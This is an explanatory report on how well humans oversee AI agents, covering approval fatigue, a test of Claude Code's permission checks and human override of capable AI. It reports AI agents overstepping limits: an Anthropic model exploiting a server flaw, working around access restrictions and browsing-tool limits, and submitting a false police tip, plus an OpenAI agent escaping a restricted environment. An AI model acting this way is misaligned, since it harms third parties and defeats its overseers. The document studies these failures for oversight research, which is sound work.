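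All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to work without the software. The result fits Bainbridge's warning that operators lose skills they leave to automation. However, the study was observational, and part of the fall in detection may have come from a heavier workload or different patients rather than lost skill. The centers performed many more colonoscopies after the software arrived, which may have left doctors with less time for each patient. Even with the software switched on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before it was introduced.

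### How often users approve an agent's requests

An AI agent can delete files, publish private data or change a live website, so reviewing only its finished work may come too late. Developers have therefore made agents ask permission before acting. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally required approval for every file it wrote and every command it ran on the user's computer, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

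Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission requests and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the approval rate at 97%. But users rejected 39% of plans, which describe what the agent intends to do over many steps.

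The high approval rate alone does not show that many users click through without reading, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, which is more than Claude Code's users do. People may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

The same example shows why attention fades. The reviewer sees 999 harmless requests for each harmful one. At 200 requests a day, a harmful one comes up about once every five working days. If reading each request properly takes ten seconds, the reviewer does nearly three hours of reading for every harmful request that comes up. Someone who approves everything unread will be right 99.9% of the time and may go days without any sign that this is a bad habit.

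People miss items more often simply because they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners search baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. Harmful requests in the example above are ten times rarer than that.

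### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic also measured detection directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, which uses an AI model to judge each action before it runs, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers who saw the command early in a session caught about 17%, while those who had already answered at least 50 requests caught about 5%. The automated check did equally well throughout a session.

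The published counts also show that a person reviewing commands after the automated check would have added little. The check let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those, about 5%. If human and automated misses had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16. A second layer of review adds less than its average performance suggests if it misses the same cases as the first.

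The exact figures may be unreliable. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in interrupting users less. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and developers might take more care with their own projects, although the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The decline over a session may partly reflect which testers got that far, since people who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner. But the testers caught only 13.6% of obvious dangers, and even a much higher rate would leave many undetected.

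The automated check also appears to perform less well on real mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. When it missed a case, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic acknowledged that the check was arguably a step backward for people who carefully review every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

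Evidence from actual use also supports the experiment's finding, though more weakly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It looked for serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. These occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

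### How habits change and what developers did

People rely less on individual approvals as they get used to an agent. Another Anthropic study, which jc-aiwiki summarizes, found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%.

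Experienced users interrupted more often, which suggests that they were still supervising. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. But more interruptions do not prove better detection, because a user might correct a harmless choice and still miss a dangerous one. Part of the shift may also come from users adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences, according to a passage from the study reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

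Many users had removed the checks more permanently. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, which leaves no backstop in a design that relies on the user to approve each action.

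Anthropic responded by making the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In late October it began extending this to most of its other Claude apps. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks the rest. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. The user's job therefore becomes more like responding to an alarm, which people generally do better than watching for a rare event.

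OpenAI took a similar approach with its coding agent, Codex. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes Codex's Auto-review feature, which gives a separate AI agent the final decision on actions that cross a set boundary.

Developers can also improve an automated check once they know what it misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples of dangerous behavior. After Anthropic made changes, the check missed 7% of these examples, down from 12%. Some of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the changes helped beyond the examples Apollo had given it.

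### The false police tip

Sometimes nobody reviews an agent's action until long after it has happened. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several such cases from the company's own tests and internal work. Claude, its AI model, had done four kinds of things that it should not have:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
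- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-browsing tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

The best-known case involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved murder, where the Philadelphia police had put a tip form. The model's instructions prohibited purchases, new accounts and anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone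 "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

Anthropic discovered the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It had taken 72 days to notice the tip, and it took another nine to tell the police, on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the delay "unacceptable".

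Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. The log review may prevent similar incidents, but by the time the review turned up the tip, only a spam label had kept the false information from detectives.

### What improves detection

Developers often try to help reviewers by having the AI explain its answer or show how confident it is. In a meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither had a significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. An explanation can help a reviewer find a flaw, but a fluent one can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

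People catch somewhat more AI errors when they have to think before accepting an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who were asked to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation. But participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most, which gives companies a reason not to adopt them.

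Requiring more effort from reviewers can also lead them to miss more errors if the extra work is required only when they object. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a data-labeling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong became less engaged and accepted more of the AI's errors, presumably because agreeing was less work. An employer could respond to this finding by making it as easy to reject an output as to approve it. In the same study, participants who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who favored it.

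Nobody has properly established how many outputs one person can review well. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that long sessions are harmful, but Anthropic did not test whether breaks or shorter sessions would help. A very high workload also prevents careful reading from the start. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak, or to concentrate on borderline grades. Both are sensible ideas for an interface, but the researchers did not measure whether they help people catch more errors.

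The doctors in Pakistan still followed bad advice after 20 hours of general training in AI. Training that includes actual failures has worked better. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. People who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned about them. Some people still accepted a wrong diagnosis, and the sample was small.

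Inserting test errors into ordinary work can have a similar effect. In a follow-up to their image experiments, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts in which targets were common and told them after each image whether they had been right. The volunteers then missed fewer rare targets but raised more false alarms. A person overseeing an AI might similarly block more harmless requests, which is often acceptable when the harmful ones are serious. Practice would not help with errors that a person could not recognize even after careful study.

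Adding a second reviewer may help less than one would expect. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared student volunteers who flew a simplified flight simulator alone or in pairs. The pairs were as likely as individuals to follow a wrong automated instruction or to miss an event that the automation had failed to report. The AI Act's two-person biometric check may have the same weakness, although those reviewers must at least work separately.

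Automated screening produced by far the largest gain in these studies, but it did so by replacing the human reviewer. It could also help a human reviewer by passing on only the requests it flags, so that a larger share of what the reviewer sees is harmful. In the earlier example, 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. If a filter flagged 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, the reviewer would see about 11 of every 1,000 requests, and roughly 1 in 12 of those would be harmful. Wolfe's experiments suggest that people would miss fewer harmful requests at that rate, but the reviewer would never see the 10% that the filter let through.

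## Whether override stays meaningful when AI exceeds human understanding

In most of the experiments on catching AI errors, a careful reviewer had a fair chance of recognizing the mistake. A more capable AI system could make mistakes that its overseer would not recognize even with unlimited time.

The MAX pilots did not know what was moving the stabilizer, but they could see the nose dropping and knew that a dive was bad. Someone who oversees an AI that designs drugs or plans research may have no such sign of trouble. A harmful recommendation may look exactly like a good one, and the harm may not appear for years.

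### Three abilities behind an override

An override is useful only if people can stop the system, know when to stop it, and do the task themselves once it has stopped. Any one of these abilities can fail while the others are intact.

| Ability | On the MAX | With a more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | The cutout switches stopped MCAS | A stop command may come too late for actions the system has already taken, such as sending a payment |
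| Know when to stop it | The Lion Air 610 crew never identified the runaway stabilizer, though they could see and feel its effects | Nothing may look wrong |
| Do the task afterward | The Ethiopian crew could not trim the aircraft by hand | Staff may no longer have the skill or the numbers to do the work |

The MAX pilots had formal authority over the aircraft but less authority in practice, largely because their controls did not always restore safe flight. With a more capable AI, the overseer might not know when to use the controls even if all of them worked.

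### What an effective overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk. The first is causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognize a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. The third is self-control, which includes being able to stay attentive and follow through on a decision. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk.

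An overseer gets no causal power from what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as pressing a broken stop button or raising objections that the workplace ignores. An unattractive option still counts, so a worker who can halt a whole production line has causal power even though halting it is expensive.

An overseer can know enough to intervene without fully understanding the system. A worker can see that a factory robot is about to hit someone without knowing anything about its software. For very capable AI, the value of human override therefore depends largely on whether overseers can recognize danger without following the system's reasoning.

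Greater capability can also weaken the other conditions. If a system is almost always right, people have good reason to attend to other things and may stop checking it properly. Sterz and colleagues also warn that overseers who have to file a report after each override may let a decision stand when they cannot explain their objection to it. This would happen often with an AI whose reasoning they cannot follow.

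Sterz and colleagues require the first three conditions for moral responsibility as well. On their account, overseers who could not have known about an error are not morally responsible for missing it, even if catching errors is their job. Overseers seem to feel this too. In an experiment that ended in a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

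### When deferring becomes the sensible choice

The pessimistic argument is that an override exists in name only once people cannot evaluate the decisions it applies to, even if they are diligent and do not have approval fatigue.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10 wrong. Its overseer objects to half of the wrong decisions and to 10% of the correct ones. That makes 104 objections, of which 99 are mistaken. If a mistaken override does as much harm as a missed error, the overseer would get better results by never objecting, and an employer who looked at the record would probably say so. The override would still exist in the software and in law, but the overseer would have good reason not to use it.

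That calculation assumes the overseer replaces the AI's decision with a worse one. An overseer who can pause the decision while somebody investigates is in a better position. If each pause takes one hour and each missed error wastes 100 hours, the 104 pauses take 104 hours and save 500, provided the investigators find the errors.

The pessimists' best argument is that this proviso may fail. If the investigators cannot recognize the errors either, the pauses do not help. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a broader version of the argument from OpenAI's leaders. In their statement on limits for AI, they wrote that even if an AI is perfectly aligned with human goals, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

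### A proof that nobody had to read

One reply is that people can often check an answer they could never have produced. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can be extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply the factors and see whether they give the original number.

A recent mathematical proof is an extreme example. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

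The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days before the certification:

1. The statement is correct. A formal version of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Alpöge therefore could not word the statement to suit his proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out.
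2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one of the independent checkers accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. He ran his checks with Claude Code, so Anthropic's AI helped both to find the proof and to check it. This matters little, because anyone can run the same checkers without Claude.

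According to KIberblick, the communities certified the proof before anyone understood it. People only had to judge whether the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and whether the checkers were reliable. Both tasks are far smaller than reading the proof, and neither gets harder as proofs get longer or stranger. In this case, people could still meaningfully reject the AI's work without understanding it.

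The method works only if somebody can formally define correctness and the definition includes everything that matters. On both accident flights, MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do when the angle-of-attack reading was high. A proof that the software met its specification would not have saved either aircraft, because the fault was in the specification.

### Research proposals have no such check

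Many decisions have no formal definition of success. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on one such decision, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. No program can determine which proposal is better, so the study compared the models' choices with those of experienced researchers.

The researchers often disagreed too. Working alone, they first scored proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussion and 68% afterward for the judgments in which researchers were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and estimated human agreement on these at 77%.

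The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time. Almost all the models scored statistically close to chance, including some that lead on other benchmarks. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so even the best model may have been little better than chance. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

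AI does much better at safety research when it can measure its results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced these failures. The agents could use public benchmarks to see whether an idea had worked. But Anthropic cautions that such tests are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that the researchers did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

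TASTE is also limited because it measures agreement with experts, not whether a proposal would have succeeded. This limit will matter more as AI improves. A model with better judgment than the experts would sometimes disagree with them, as would a model with worse judgment. An overseer could not distinguish the two by using the score or by relying on the same experts.

Polished writing can make the overseer's job harder still. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers that human researchers later published. In a blinded review, experts found that the AI proposals trailed the human papers least in presentation and most in expected success. Presentation is the easiest quality to see, so a reviewer in a hurry would probably overrate the proposals.

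*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) notes that many of the tasks people hope AI will do to manage its own risks lack practical feedback from experiments. A research proposal is a more realistic example of these tasks than the Riemann hypothesis.

### Using AI to help people judge

Another hope is that other AI systems can help overseers judge what they could not judge alone. One method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018):

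1. A person asks a question, and two AI systems give different answers.
2. The systems take turns arguing for their own answer and pointing out flaws in the other's argument.
3. They narrow the dispute to a point that the person can check.
4. The person picks a winner, and developers train the systems to win.

For example, suppose two systems disagree about whether a 1,000-page analysis of a drug trial is sound. One argues that page 412 wrongly excludes patients who became ill. The other has to defend that exclusion, and the judge needs to read only that page. The method assumes that defending a lie is harder than exposing one. In an idealized mathematical model, a judge with limited computing power can use two perfect debaters to settle questions far beyond what it could check alone.

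In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read. These human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. But the debaters could quote passages that a program had verified, so the judges always had some evidence they could trust. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used AI models as judges. They found that debate did not consistently improve on letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge.

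The discussions in TASTE suggest why. Some researchers disagreed because one had misread a proposal, a mistake that a debate can easily expose. Others disagreed about how well a technique would work, and quoting the proposal would not settle that. Two debaters may also share a mistake that neither points out, especially if they are copies of the same model.

A more modest form of help is for the system to narrow the overseer's choice. Sterz and colleagues describe a technique called conformal prediction, which works as follows:

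1. The system produces a list of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%.
2. If the list has one answer, the system acts on it.
3. If the list has several, a person chooses among them.

On some tasks, people and the system together were more accurate when people had to choose from the list. But developers set the length of the lists using past cases with known correct answers, and the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble those. Even then, with a 95% guarantee, up to about 50 lists in 1,000 would leave out the correct answer.

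Researchers are also trying to train capable models with weak supervision. In their experiments, a less capable model stands in for the human and trains a more capable one. They measure how much of the lost performance the method recovers:

share recovered = (score with the method − score with weak supervision) ÷ (score with correct answers − score with weak supervision)

If weak supervision gives a score of 60, correct answers give 80 and a new method gives 70, the method has recovered half the gap. According to the blog Intelligibberish (2026), two researchers at Anthropic recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, while nine Claude agents recovered 97% in five days. This is a large advance, but the researchers could calculate the share only because they had the correct answers. People would not have those answers for the decisions that most need this kind of supervision.

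### Setting goals and limits

People may not need to judge a very capable AI's individual decisions. A patient can judge a treatment by whether it works, and a company's board can set a budget and a strategy without approving each purchase. On this view, overseers should decide what the AI is for, restrict what it may do, and watch the results.

The redesigned MAX has a limit of this kind on stabilizer movement, and the software disables MCAS if the stabilizer moves past it. A hospital could similarly prevent an AI from prescribing more than an approved dose, even if no doctor could follow the AI's reasoning.

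This is probably the most practical of the optimistic arguments, because people can define limits in advance, without time pressure. But someone has to foresee the harm and choose the right quantity to limit. Boeing originally limited each MCAS command but not the total from repeated commands. Judging an AI by its results also works poorly if the results come late or are irreversible.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

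In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much control people should hand over to AI, a dispute Mills (2026) described on 25 November in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. They reasoned that once AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

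Mills also cited Amodei's past remarks. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if that made the decisions worse. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

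Executives at other companies had already objected to a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). In an October lecture, his colleague Dean Ball criticized what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will take over from people as the driving force in society. He said that people share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), and presented it as his own view, not necessarily OpenAI's.

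Amodei responded to Mills's Axios report the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He said the report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by the report. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for talking about human control without substantially changing what they build. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with that criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

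Amodei and his rivals all say publicly that people should govern. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is reasonable, since a passenger can let a car drive without letting it choose the destination. The distinction is harder to maintain when the task is to draft a national budget that no legislator can evaluate. Legislators would still vote, but in practice the AI might make most of the choices. Amodei's rivals have the same difficulty, because a promise to preserve human agency does not explain how people will evaluate such a budget.

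Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

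OpenAI suggests tracking capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words or word fragments. Perplexity is easy to compute but only indirectly related to oversight, because two models with the same perplexity might differ greatly in how well people can follow what they do. The proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

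### What happens after the system stops

Constantin reports that OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models "at a real competitive cost" after one of its AI agents broke out of a restricted training environment in September. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, pausing was a real but unattractive option. It was probably easier than stopping a product that customers use every day.

Suppose a hospital has 20 radiologists who each read 50 scans a day, or 1,000 in total. The hospital buys an AI to read most scans and, over the years, reduces its staff to five radiologists. Its overseers then discover a fault that makes the AI misread 2% of scans. If they stop the AI, the remaining radiologists can read 250 scans a day and the other 750 go unread. If they leave it running, about 20 patients a day get a wrong result. The hospital may well keep using a system it knows is faulty, because its overseers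 can stop the AI but no longer have a safe alternative.

Dependence can also make faults harder to notice. The radiologists who left could have taken over the work, and they were also the most likely to recognize a misread scan. The five who remain may lose some of their skill, as the Polish doctors may have done after they began using AI in colonoscopies.

AI companies are becoming dependent on their own products. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September and speeds up development of the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Engineers could stop using Claude and the existing code would still run, but they would have to maintain a great deal of code that no person had written, and they would work much more slowly than their competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario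 Amodei, argues for keeping meaningful human supervision over AI that helps build its successors, because the technology might otherwise advance faster than people can control it.

Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a more general dependence in the future, with people no longer understanding the financial and political systems they live under. People already rely on many systems that no single person understands, but those systems usually have specialists who can repair each part. If AI replaced the specialists as well, people could still stop a failing system but would have nobody to run a substitute.

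An organization can preserve a safe alternative if it plans for one. The revised MAX has one, because it can fly safely with MCAS switched off. A hospital could keep enough radiologists for urgent scans and arrange for another hospital to read the rest. It could also keep a second AI system, although this would help only if it did not share the first one's fault. These arrangements cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, and competitors that skip them will have lower costs. A regulator could require the hospital to switch the AI off for a day when the system is working normally and count how many urgent scans go unread.
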